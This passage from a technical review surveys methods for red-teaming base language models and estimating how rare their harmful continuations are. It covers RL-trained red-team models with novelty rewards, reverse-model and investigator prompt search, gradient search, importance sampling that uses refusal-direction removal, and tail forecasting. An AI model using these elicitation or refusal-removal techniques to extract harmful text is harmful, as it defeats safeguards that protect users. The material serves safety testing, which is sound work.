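where τ is the weight of the penalty. This has the same form as the few-shot weight above, with the pool of zero-shot questions in place of the reference model. Stochastic few-shot generation therefore draws its examples from roughly the distribution that penalized reinforcement learning aims for, without any training, though the questions it then writes only resemble the examples.

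If A and B are equally likely under the reference model, a τ of 0.1 gives A 52.5 percent of the draws and B 47.5 percent. With a τ of 0.001, A is about 22,000 times as likely as B. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the penalty prevents collapse, meaning that every prompt the reference model could write keeps some probability. This guarantee is weak for a tester, because a sample of 1,000 prompts at the smaller τ would usually not include B.

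The red-team model may also be unable to represent the best distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes this case. Suppose a varied strategy succeeds 90 percent of the time at a KL divergence of 1, and a repetitive one succeeds 95 percent of the time at a divergence of 6. The repetitive strategy scores better once the penalty weight falls below 0.01, because its 5-point advantage then outweighs the penalty for its extra divergence. A strategy that was both varied and successful would score better than either, but training can't reach it because the model can't represent it.

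Strengthening the penalty is only a partial remedy, because it also holds the red-team model close to a reference model that may be bad at finding harm. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead proposes dividing the reward by the probability that the model currently gives the outcome. This raises the reward for rare outcomes, and the model learns to produce each outcome in proportion to its original reward, so A and B would be almost equally common. A search for harmful text may then sample low-reward prompts too often. If 100 prompts each have a reward of 0.9 and a million each have a reward of 0.001, about 92 percent of the samples would come from the million nearly harmless prompts.

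### Paying for novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, gave the red-team model a reason to write prompts it hadn't written before. It maximizes the average of

R(y) − β × KL − λ × log π(x | z) + B₁(x) + B₂(x)

Here z is the text given to the red-team model, x is the prompt it writes and y is the tested model's continuation. R(y) is the toxicity score, and the KL term is the usual penalty. The third term is an entropy bonus, which is larger when the red-team model gave x a low probability π(x | z). B₁ and B₂ are novelty rewards that compare x with all the prompts written earlier in training. B₁ is lower when x shares word sequences with those prompts, and B₂ is lower when x is similar to them in meaning, as measured by sentence embeddings.

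In a simplified version with one novelty term, the reward is a prompt's toxicity score minus its similarity to earlier prompts. A familiar prompt that scores 0.9 for toxicity and 0.8 for similarity gets 0.1, while a new prompt that scores 0.6 for toxicity and 0.2 for similarity gets 0.4. Each repetition also makes a prompt less novel, which lowers its reward. An entropy bonus doesn't depend on earlier prompts, so a model could keep satisfying it by choosing at random among the same few dozen prompts.

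In the experiment most relevant to base models, Hong and colleagues took the first four words of a movie review, had the red-team model add a few more, and gave the result to the tested model to continue. Both models were versions of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. The tested model had extra training on movie reviews, which made its continuations more coherent. It therefore wasn't quite the original base model, but it had no instruction or refusal training. Each method generated 100,000 prompts, and the researchers ran each method three times.

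The novelty rewards produced about as many toxic continuations as ordinary reinforcement learning at every toxicity threshold, and the successful prompts were much more varied in both wording and meaning. The researchers also tried simpler remedies:

- A stronger KL penalty increased variety but lowered the share of toxic continuations, and no setting matched the new method on both.
- Raising the red-team model's sampling temperature from 0.7 to as high as 2.0 increased variety, but much less than the novelty rewards did.
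- The entropy bonus alone slightly improved variety of meaning and did nothing for variety of wording.
- Penalizing shared word sequences improved both kinds of variety, and combining all three terms gave the most.

This is good evidence that memory helps, although on a very small model. It doesn't show that the search found every kind of harmful continuation, since two prompts can differ in wording and still exploit the same weakness. The classifier that supplied the reward also judged the results, so some of the variety may come from the classifier's errors. Hong and colleagues' separate test on a chat model gives a reason to suspect this, because several of the successes they print are polite corrections of an odd question. A different classifier rated one of these corrections 94 percent likely to be toxic.

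Researchers still test such methods on text continuation. *RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for red-team models trained by reinforcement learning, includes it with prompts of at most ten tokens and adds a score that combines toxicity and diversity. A combined score makes methods easy to rank, but testers should report toxicity and diversity separately, because varied mild continuations and repetitive severe ones could get the same score.

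### Deciding what to look for

All of these searches start with a scorer. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, argue that this skips the hard part, which is defining the harm. If a good classifier for the harm already exists, a developer could use it to filter the training data or the outputs. But a tester often has only a rough idea of what might go wrong and has to read what the model writes first. The researchers split the work into three steps and tried them on GPT-2-XL, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters.

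1. To explore, they sampled 80,000 sentences from the model without a prompt. The method then groups sentences by the model's internal activations and draws equally from each group, so that common kinds of text don't crowd out rare ones.
2. To establish a measure, they labeled the sentences and trained five classifiers on the labels. People would normally do the labeling, but in this experiment an existing toxicity classifier stood in for them, with any sentence above a probability of 0.1 counting as toxic. Fewer than 1 percent of the sentences did.
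3. To exploit the model's weaknesses, they trained a smaller GPT-2 by reinforcement learning to write prompts. Its reward combined the new classifiers' confidence that the continuation was harmful with a bonus for prompts that differed from others in the same batch.

The stand-in classifier labeled 31 percent of the continuations of these prompts toxic, averaged over two runs. That is more than 30 times the rate without a prompt, but the comparison overstates the effect of the search. The trained model had learned to write about subjects such as gender, homosexuality and the police, and ordinary sentences on those subjects would probably also have raised the rate. A fairer baseline would use prompts on the same subjects written by a model without this training. The threshold of 0.1 is also low, so some of the continuations counted as toxic may be mild.

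When Casper and colleagues removed the diversity bonus, the prompts collapsed into repetitions of "would" and "you," and none of the continuations were toxic. Collapse can therefore make a search fail completely. Hong and colleagues found a version of this bonus less effective than their novelty rewards. But they describe it as rewarding varied responses from the tested model, while Casper and colleagues describe a reward for varied prompts, so the comparison may not test the original method.

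The need to define the harm carefully is clearer in their second experiment, a search for prompts that made an instruction-trained version of GPT-3 write false statements. Casper and colleagues had people label 20,000 of the model's statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. They added the third label because many statements in the samples they read fit neither of the others. A search using classifiers trained on these labels led the model to make political claims like those found in misinformation, and the share of statements classified as false rose from 30 to 74 percent. Those classifiers recognized only 44 percent of the false statements in a validation set, so the 74 percent figure is unreliable.

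A control experiment ran the same search with classifiers trained on an existing dataset of true and false claims. The share of completions that these classifiers labeled false rose from 61 to 95 percent. But the completions were mostly toxic or violent text that made no factual claim, and they showed no tendency to be false. The difference between what the two searches found is better evidence for the custom labels than the percentages are. A "neither" label is especially useful for a base model, because much of its output is fragments, lists and quotations that a true-or-false classifier isn't trained to judge.

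### Working backward from the harmful text

A tester who knows which text to look for can train a model to guess a prompt that could produce it. Pfau, Infanger and colleagues pretrained a model on text with its tokens in reverse order (*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors using Reverse Language Models*, 2023). Given a harmful sentence, the model generates text that might have come before it. They used this model to guide a beam search for prompts that made the sentence likely under an ordinary model.

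The opening most likely to have preceded a text can differ from the one most likely to elicit it. Suppose one opening appears in 1 document in 1,000 and leads to the harmful sentence 1 percent of the time, while another appears in 1 in a million and leads to it 90 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a perfect reverse model would generate the common opening about 11 times as often as the rare one. This suits a tester who cares about ordinary use, but one who wants the worst prompt has to score the generated openings with the forward model and keep those that make the harmful sentence most likely, as the beam search does.

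Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, added training that favors more effective prompts. In one experiment with the base version of Llama-3.1 8B, they took a million 64-token passages of web text, generated a greedy continuation of each with the model, and trained a copy of the model, the investigator, to write the passage when given the continuation. They then used the investigator to generate several prompts for each of 25,000 other continuations and trained it to prefer the prompts that made the continuation more probable.

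This preference training can collapse into asking the model to repeat the text, which is the echo problem again. To prevent this, Li and colleagues trained in rounds, each penalizing prompts that the earlier rounds' investigators would have written. In the second round, the investigator began opening its prompts with a table of facts, and in the third, it wrote openings that led naturally into the text. The table below gives the results on 4,096 continuations that the investigators had not seen. The first two columns are log-probabilities of the desired continuation, so values closer to zero are better.

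| Investigator | Average prompt | Best of several prompts | Entropy (variety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on swapped pairs only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| After one round of preference training | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Four rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

The combined investigator's prompts are worse on average than the single-round investigator's, but its best prompt is better, which is what matters for a worst-prompt score. These texts were all ordinary web text that the model had already produced from a known passage, so the experiment shows that the method can recover prompts for a current base model, but not that such a model will write rare harmful text. Reverse models have since been used for other tasks. For example, *Ledom* (2025) describes one that helps rank a forward model's answers to mathematics problems.

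### Compared with gradient search

| | Prompts written by a language model | Prompts found with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Samples only; investigators and reverse models also use token probabilities | The weights |
| Fluency | Good at first, but reinforcement learning can erode it | Usually gibberish |
| Diversity | Wide at first, but narrows as the search optimizes | One prompt per run, often different from run to run |
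| Cost | Most of it comes before the first prompt | About the same for every new target text |
| Failures found | Subjects and situations in which the model often writes harmful text | Odd token sequences that make a chosen text likely |

The difference in compute can be large. GCG, with its published settings, tests 256,000 prompts for a single target text. Training Li and colleagues' investigator took roughly a million continuations and half a million scored prompts, about as many calls to the tested model as GCG would make for six texts. After that, the investigator could propose 25 prompts for each new text. That count excludes the compute used to train the investigator itself, which has 8 billion parameters, so gradient search still takes less compute for one or two texts. Simple sampling doesn't always need a large red-team model. In Perez and colleagues' zero-shot test, the 7-billion-parameter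 model drew offensive replies 4.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than the one 40 times its size.

One direct comparison on a base model favors prompts written by a language model. Pfau and colleagues report that, on Pythia-160M, prompts from their reverse model of the same size made toxic continuations more probable than GCG's prompts did. Their prompts were also more likely than GCG's to work on Llama 2. Fluent prompts might transfer better because different models learn similar things from ordinary text, whereas the effect of gibberish depends more on one model's peculiarities. But Pythia-160M is tiny, and GCG's results depend heavily on its search budget, so the comparison doesn't settle which method would work better on a large base model.

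A red-team model rarely writes the kinds of text that were rare in its training data, and Perez and colleagues warn that its biases limit which subjects it covers. If it was trained on much the same web text as the tested model, it may never produce the strange prompt that a gradient search would find in an hour. Gradient search requires someone to choose the target text or a score to maximize, and a gibberish prompt gives little idea of which ordinary documents might lead to the same harm.

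For a base model with public weights, it makes sense to start with zero-shot prompts, written as document openings instead of questions, and to read a sample of the continuations before choosing a scorer. Few-shot generation can then focus on the harms found in that sample, as Korbak and colleagues did over ten rounds to compare pretraining objectives. The resulting harmful continuations can serve as target texts for a gradient search, so the tester doesn't have to guess what the model might write.

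## Estimating how rare harmful continuations are

Finding a prompt that draws harmful text from the model doesn't tell the tester how often such text would appear if nobody were searching. If the prompt distribution gives every prompt a known probability, the tester can calculate a lower bound on the average harm rate by multiplying the probability of the prompt found by its elicitation probability. Suppose prompts consist of 20 tokens drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 50,000. Any single prompt then has a probability of about 1 in 10^94, so the bound is no higher than that. The true rate could still be one in a thousand, because an enormous number of other prompts may work just as well. To calculate it, the tester would have to add up the contributions of all these prompts, which are too many for any search to list.

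Statisticians call the chance of a rare event under a stated distribution a tail probability. The choice of prompt and the sampling of the continuation both involve chance, but most estimation methods handle only one of them. An estimate is therefore meaningful only if the tester says what was fixed and what was random.

### What plain sampling can show

Suppose a tester draws n samples and the scorer flags none of them. For a harm rate of p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n, as before. By convention, we rule out any p that would make such a clean result less than 5 percent likely, so the upper limit solves

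(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean samples, the rate is below 0.0003 at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million clean samples.

The limit applies only to the distribution the tester sampled from. Sampling 10,000 continuations of one prompt gives a limit on that prompt's elicitation probability, while sampling one continuation for each of 10,000 random prompts gives a limit on the average harm rate across prompts. The limit also covers only harm that the scorer can detect. If the scorer catches 80 percent of harmful continuations, the limit on the true rate rises from 3/n to 3.75/n.

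An estimate based on only a few hits is imprecise, because its relative error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of hits. Ten hits in 10,000 samples give an estimate of 0.001, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Reducing the relative error to 10 percent takes about 100 hits, which means about a million samples if the rate is one in 10,000.

### Importance sampling

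Importance sampling reduces this cost. The tester samples from a second distribution, called the proposal, in which harmful text is common, and then corrects for the switch. Let p(x | c) be the probability that the tested model continues prompt c with x, let q(x | c) be the same for the proposal, and let h(x, c) be 1 for harmful text and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability is

Σ p(x | c) h(x, c) = Σ q(x | c) × [p(x | c) / q(x | c)] × h(x, c)

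where both sums run over all possible continuations. The right side only multiplies and divides by q, but it is now an average over samples from the proposal. The tester can therefore draw k continuations from the proposal and calculate

(1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c)] × h(xᵢ, c)

The ratio in brackets is the sample's weight. If a harmful continuation is 100 times as likely under the proposal as under the model, it counts as one hundredth of a hit. The estimate is correct on average for any proposal that can produce every harmful continuation the model can.

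In the ferry example from the beginning, "midnight" has a probability of 0.685 percent at temperature 0.5 and 12.0 percent at temperature 2. Suppose we estimate the first probability using the model at temperature 2 as the proposal. Each "midnight" then has a weight of 0.00685/0.120, or 0.057. We expect 60 of them in 500 samples, which gives the correct value of 60 × 0.057/500, or 0.00685, with a relative error of about 12 percent. Plain sampling at temperature 0.5 would produce only three or four in 500 samples, with a relative error of 54 percent.

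The ideal proposal would generate only harmful continuations, in the same proportions as the model does. Every sample's weight would then equal the elicitation probability, so one sample would be enough to estimate it. But building this proposal requires knowing that probability, so practical methods approximate the proposal.

This is difficult for long texts because a text's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 100 tokens is 10 percent less likely under the model than under the proposal, the weight is about 0.00003, and if each is 10 percent more likely, the weight is almost 14,000. Small differences per token can therefore make nearly the whole estimate depend on one or two samples.

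Samples from a proposal can also miss a kind of harm entirely. Suppose a model writes insults after a certain prompt once in 20,000 samples and threats equally often, so the true rate of harm is one in 10,000. The proposal writes insults half the time but threats only once in 100,000 samples. With 500 samples from the proposal, the tester will see no threats 99.5 percent of the time and will report a rate of about one in 20,000, half the true rate, with a misleadingly small margin of error. In the other 0.5 percent of cases, a single threat has a weight of 5 and pushes the estimate to over 100 times the true rate, which is why the method is still correct on average.

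Scoring errors can distort the estimate even more. Ordinary text often has a weight near 1 or above, while real hits may have weights near 0.0001, so one harmless sentence that the scorer wrongly flags can count as much as 10,000 real hits. The tester should read the heaviest hits first and report what share of the estimate comes from the largest one. Repeating the estimate with a different proposal also helps to check it, but won't reveal harm that both proposals miss.

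### Sampling from a less safe copy

Angell and colleagues build the proposal by making the tested model less safe through activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs. For harmful requests, they use 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to calculate the refusal direction described earlier. Partly removing this direction from the activations makes the model more willing to comply, without any training.

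Removing too much of it makes harmful text common but also makes the copy write very differently from the original, which spreads out the weights. Two adjustments keep the copy close:

- Mixing draws each token from a blend of the steered copy and the original. If the original makes up a share α of the blend, no token's ratio can exceed 1/α.
- Switching uses the steered copy for the opening tokens and the original for the rest. After the switch, every ratio is 1, so only the opening affects the weight.

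Switching suits chat models because a response that begins by complying often continues to comply. To choose the strength of the steering, the mixture and the switching point, Angell and colleagues sampled responses to a tenth of the requests under many random settings. They picked the setting that gave the harmful samples the highest log-probability, after weighting each sample by how likely the original model was to write it. On every model, the chosen setting had a lower error than the alternatives they tried.

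The resulting estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples per request, but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method can estimate a rate of one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 plain samples would contain 0.05 hits on average, and about 95 percent of the time they would contain none. The researchers also tested for flattery and invented facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each trait. The method was at least as accurate as plain sampling for both, and it helped most when the behavior was rare.

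These comparisons can't confirm the lowest estimates. Angell and colleagues left out requests that produced no harmful continuation in 10,000 plain samples, and a request with a true rate of one in 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of producing none. Some of their estimates are far lower, including one of five in a trillion. It's safer to read such a figure as meaning that harmful continuations are too rare to measure.

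To test how much wording matters, the researchers also had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests and applied the method to them. The rewordings often changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For example, the request with the estimate of five in a trillion had a rewording with an estimate of 0.0015. Plain sampling supported the general result. On 100 requests with 100 samples each, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave at least one harmful response to 11 percent of the original requests and to 61 percent of the rewordings with the highest estimates. A tiny elicitation probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will respond safely when someone else words the same request differently.

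### Building a proposal for a base model

A base model has little or no refusal behavior to remove, so a tester needs another way to make harmful text common. Angell and colleagues mention prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives to steering. The tester could also steer with the difference between the model's activations on abusive and ordinary passages, much as they did for flattery.

Prompting is the simplest option after a successful search, because the search has produced a prefix that elicits harm. The tester samples continuations with the prefix, then calculates each continuation's probability with and without it. Suppose a 30-token continuation has a log-probability of −60 with the prefix and −70 without it. Its weight is e^(−10), or about 0.000045. If 80 percent of the samples were harmful and all had this weight, the estimated elicitation probability of the original prompt would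 be 0.000036.

A single prefix tends to elicit one kind of harm, as in the example with insults and threats. Using several prefixes and including some samples from the unmodified model is safer. The weight then has to use the probability of the continuation under the whole mixture rather than under the prefix that produced it.

The probabilities must also match the decoding settings. If the stated setting is top-k sampling, any continuation containing a token outside the top k has zero probability and so gets zero weight. If 5 percent of the proposal's tokens fall outside the top k, only about 21 percent of its 30-token continuations will have nonzero weight. This wastes most of the samples but doesn't bias the result.

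### Rare outputs over random prompts

Importance sampling over continuations can't find a bad prompt that the tester never tries. To estimate how often bad prompts occur, the tester has to use importance sampling over prompts too, drawing more of the prompts that are likely to elicit the behavior.

Wu and Hilton studied a simple version of this problem, with greedy decoding and a single target token. They used three transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code, and eight prompt distributions. These included random English words, Spanish tokens, Python code and strings of hexadecimal characters. In every distribution, the tokens were independent of each other. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random prompts to get accurate probabilities and then chose 256 rare target tokens. Each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 model calls per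 token, so plain sampling would usually find no hits. They compared four methods:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling uses gradients to find which tokens at each position raise the score of the target token, and makes those tokens more common. It still draws each position separately.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time and favoring prompts that give the target a high score. It adapts the token swaps of GCG, and it can find combinations of tokens that work only together.
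- Quadratic Logit Decomposition doesn't look for prompts that work. It takes the model's final internal vector for each random prompt, splits it into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. The estimate is the share of these artificial vectors that would produce the target token.
- Gaussian Logit Difference fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then reads off the chance that the gap closes.

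Quadratic Logit Decomposition can turn 65,536 vectors into 4.3 billion combinations of their two parts. But its estimate is wrong if the parts depend on each other, which can happen even when they are uncorrelated.

The two importance sampling methods were the most accurate on average. Quadratic Logit Decomposition came next, and Gaussian Logit Difference was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. Of the two importance sampling methods, the one that treats positions separately did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. That would favor the random walk for a modern base model, but the largest model they tested had only four layers.

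Their accuracy measure, with p as the true probability and q as the estimate, is

p/q − log(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. This suits safety work, where underestimates are more dangerous. But before scoring the estimates, the researchers adjusted them with a curve fitted to known probabilities of other tokens. They needed to do this partly because many raw estimates were zero, for which the measure is undefined. A tester who doesn't know any of the true probabilities can't make this adjustment, so estimates in practice would probably be worse.

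Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can supply a proposal, as long as the tester can calculate the weights. In principle, the language models that write prompts could also help estimate how rare harmful prompts are. Each prompt's weight would be its probability under the stated distribution divided by its probability under the red-team model. This requires a distribution that assigns probabilities to prompts, which a list of web pages doesn't do. Wu and Hilton suggest defining the distribution with a separate generative model. A base model could serve as that model, since it can write openings from nothing and give the exact probability of each one.

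Importance sampling over prompts still depends on finding prompts that produce the target output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled summary of its input. Finding an input with a chosen hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. For this reason, they remain interested in methods like Quadratic Logit Decomposition, despite its weaker results.

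### Choosing promising texts while they are being written

Ordinary importance sampling scores a continuation only after it is complete, so most of the computation may go into harmless text. Sequential Monte Carlo generates many continuations in parallel and, at intervals, drops the unpromising ones and copies the promising ones. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo uses a function called a twist to estimate how likely each unfinished text is to end up harmful.

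Suppose the next token is A with 90 percent probability or B with 10 percent. Continuations that start with A become harmful 0.1 percent of the time, and those that start with B become harmful 5 percent of the time. The overall chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.59 percent. About 85 percent of harmful continuations start with B, so an accurate twist would make the sampler choose B 85 percent of the time. Sampling this way at every token would produce only harmful continuations, in the same relative proportions as the model generates them, which is the ideal proposal described earlier.

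Zhao and colleagues developed twisted sequential Monte Carlo for language models in 2024. Wu and Hilton describe it as a more advanced version of their own importance sampling, and say it addresses the general problem of estimating the total weight of a distribution over texts. To apply it to harm, we can give each continuation the weight p(x | c) h(x, c), so that the total is the elicitation probability. One run can then provide both an estimate of this probability and a set of harmful continuations to read.

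A good twist is hard to get because, in practice, the tester has to train it, and rare harm provides few training examples. A text that looks harmless until its last sentence may get a low score early and be dropped. If this happens to most texts of a certain kind, the estimate will again usually be too low. Angell and colleagues describe a related study by Dorman and colleagues that used a random walk through a model's outputs to study rare behavior. But the model wrote simple stories and the experiments measured readability, so they provide little evidence about harmful text.

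### Forecasting from the worst prompts tested

All the methods so far need examples of the rare event, except for the two that extrapolate from internal activity. Jones and colleagues instead measure elicitation probabilities for a modest number of prompts and forecast the highest probabilities among many more. Even if none of the tested prompts is dangerous, it may be possible to predict when a dangerous one is likely to appear from how the highest probabilities rise with the number of prompts.

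They convert each elicitation probability p to a score,

−log(−log p)

which increases with p. The forecast assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line. The procedure is then short:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of each test prompt and convert it to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and record the share of test prompts at or above each one.
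3. Fit a line between these scores and the logarithms of the shares.
4. Extend the line to a smaller share, such as one prompt in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

Suppose the top 1 percent of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.000001, and the top 0.1 percent have at least 0.0001. On this scale, a straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Here −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so the factor is two thirds.

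| Share of prompts | −log p | Score | Elicitation probability at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (measured) | 13.82 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| Top 0.1% (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| Top 0.01% (forecast) | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| Top 0.001% (forecast) | 4.09 | −1.41 | 0.017 |

The best of 100,000 prompts would therefore have an elicitation probability of roughly 1.7 percent. The double logarithm keeps forecast probabilities below 1. If we had instead assumed that p rises a hundredfold each time, the last row would be 1 and the next would be 100, which is impossible for a probability.

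The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the measurements. If the second measured value were 0.00005 instead of 0.0001, the value in the last row would be 0.006, and if it were 0.0002, the last value would be 0.039. Fitting ten points rather than two helps, but those ten points are still the most extreme values in one random sample.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values follows one of three families of distributions. The line is straight for one of these, the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues choose this family by analogy with how language models improve during training. The analogy makes the choice plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from how accurate the forecasts are.

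### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each question. In most experiments, the elicitation probability was the probability of one fixed answer, which takes a single pass through the model to calculate. The comparison method is called log-normal because it assumes −log p follows a log-normal distribution. It fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary prompts influence its forecast more than extreme ones do.

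Each error in the table is the average difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the true value, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast quantity | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
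| Chance of at least one harmful output, one sample per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The new method is clearly better, but its average error of 1.7 still means being wrong by a factor of about 50. The errors vary widely. Jones and colleagues report that 72 percent of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If this covers the same forecasts as the table, the others must have been wrong by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. More test queries reduced the typical error, from a factor of about 100 with 100 queries to about 20 with 1,000. The new method also underestimated less often, which is the more dangerous kind of error (34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline).

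Two of the four models tested were the base models behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. But Jones and colleagues report errors pooled across all four, so it isn't clear whether the forecasts work better or worse on base models.

The fixed answer is a convenient stand-in for harm, but it misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses per query and counted those containing a substance-specific keyword. Forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for using the highest value seen in the test. The probabilities were much larger in this test, which leaves less room for errors of several orders of magnitude. Keywords are also an imperfect measure of harm because they can appear in harmless responses.

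A forecast can also help to plan a search. Jones and colleagues considered a tester who can generate many queries with one red-team model or fewer with a better one that uses more compute per query. The forecasts correctly predicted which model would find the higher elicitation probability 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the more common winner. When the two outcomes differed by more than a factor of 100, where the choice matters most, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

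Angell and colleagues tried a simpler forecast that doesn't require fitting a line. If F is the share of test prompts whose elicitation probability is at or below a threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − F^n. With 1 percent of test prompts above the threshold, 100 new prompts would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one above it. The forecast worked well when they used 30 percent of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the other 70 percent. But it gives a probability of zero for any threshold above the highest value in the test, so it can't predict prompts worse than those already seen.

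Both forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. This assumption fails when someone downloads a base model and runs a gradient search. Extrapolation also works only if the danger rises gradually across prompts. In model B, where one prompt in 10,000 is bad, 1,000 random prompts would usually all have an elicitation probability of zero, so a line fitted to them couldn't predict the bad one.

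### Reaching severe behavior in stages

Another approach breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. An event with a one in 1,000 chance of occurring is hard to sample, but it may consist of three steps that each have a one in ten chance. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) uses this idea in RareTrap, a method that needs only the tested model's responses.

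RareTrap first defines a prompt distribution. It draws 200 random numbers and uses a fixed formula to convert them to 40 points in the embedding space of a second model, called the surrogate. The token nearest each point becomes part of the prompt. The tokens need not form a sentence, but the distribution is explicit and repeatable, and small changes to the 200 numbers produce related prompts.

The estimate then works as follows:

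1. Draw 1,000 prompts and score the severity of each response.
2. Keep the 100 most severe cases and use the lowest score among them as a new minimum.
3. Starting from these 100 cases, take small random steps to produce 900 more, rejecting any step whose response falls below the minimum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the current set reaches the target severity.

If p₀ is the share kept at each stage, m is the number of levels including the first, and N is the size of each set, the estimate is

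p₀^(m−1) × hits/N

For Qwen3-14B, Eshra and colleagues estimated the probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The minimum length rose from 330 tokens to 562, and in the third set 394 of the 1,000 cases reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate was therefore 0.1² × 394/1,000, or 0.0039, and required 2,800 model calls.

Plain sampling would have produced about 11 hits on average from the same number of calls, so the gain here was small. The gain is larger for rarer events. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, one estimate was 0.00023 after 3,700 calls, where plain sampling would have averaged less than one hit.

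Eshra and colleagues tested the method on runaway length and extreme repetition, not on harmful text. Scores for both rise in small steps, which the method's stages need. A toxicity classifier also gives a continuous score, so the method might work for abuse. It would fail with a yes-or-no scorer. If 99 percent of responses score zero, the 100 highest-scoring of 1,000 will include 90 harmless ones, and the minimum score will never rise. The researchers acknowledge that ties can bias their estimates even with finer scores. The method would also have trouble with a model that goes straight from harmless text to severe harm, because there would be no intermediate responses to build on.

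The estimates also depend heavily on the surrogate. For Qwen3.8-27B, the probability of extreme repetition was 0.050 with one surrogate and 0.0009 with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their numbers as reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of what users will encounter. With the same surrogate for every open-weight model, the probability of runaway length ranged from 0.0013 for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 1 for Phi-4-reasoning. Such comparisons are useful, but the tester should repeat them with a second surrogate before ranking the models.

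In four cases where plain sampling could check the estimate, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within plain sampling's 95 percent interval. Much rarer events can't be checked this way. For those events, one risk is that all 100 starting cases lie in the same part of the prompt space and small steps never reach a different kind of prompt that is equally bad.

### Choosing a method for a base model

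A tester with the weights of a base model can start with plain samples from random prompts, which give a bound that is hard to dispute. For the most worrying prompts found by a search, importance sampling can then estimate how often related but more ordinary prompts lead to the same harm. To predict what will happen over millions of uses, the tester can fit a line to the highest elicitation probabilities, preferably measured with importance sampling rather than from one fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues suggest combining importance sampling with this extrapolation.

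Every estimate should come with the number of hits, the number of model calls and the results of repeated runs. Estimates below about one in 10,000 deserve extra caution, because the published checks on long outputs rarely cover lower rates. None of these methods corrects for the scorer's false alarms, which can outnumber the real cases when harm is rare.

| Method | What is fixed and what varies | Access needed | How it fails |
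|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Either one prompt with random continuations, or random prompts | Samples | Finds nothing when the rate is far below 1/n |
| Importance sampling with a steered copy (Angell and colleagues) | Prompt fixed, continuation random | Weights | Misses harm that the copy rarely writes; a few large weights can dominate |
| Importance sampling over prompts (Wu and Hilton) | Target token and greedy decoding fixed, prompt random | Weights and a prompt distribution with known probabilities | Needs to find prompts that work; tested on single tokens in very small models |
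| Quadratic Logit Decomposition (Wu and Hilton) | Target token and greedy decoding fixed, prompt random | Internal activations | Wrong when the two parts of the internal vector depend on each other |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Prompt fixed, continuation random | Token probabilities and a trained twist | Drops texts that turn harmful late |
| Line through the highest scores (Jones and colleagues) | Prompt distribution fixed, number of prompts grows | Token probabilities for a fixed answer, or many samples per prompt | Misses sudden jumps and prompts from a different distribution |
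| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | Surrogate and greedy decoding fixed, prompt random | Responses only, plus a surrogate's embeddings | Stalls on tied scores; changes with the surrogate; not tested on harmful text |

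## Checking that a search result means what it seems to

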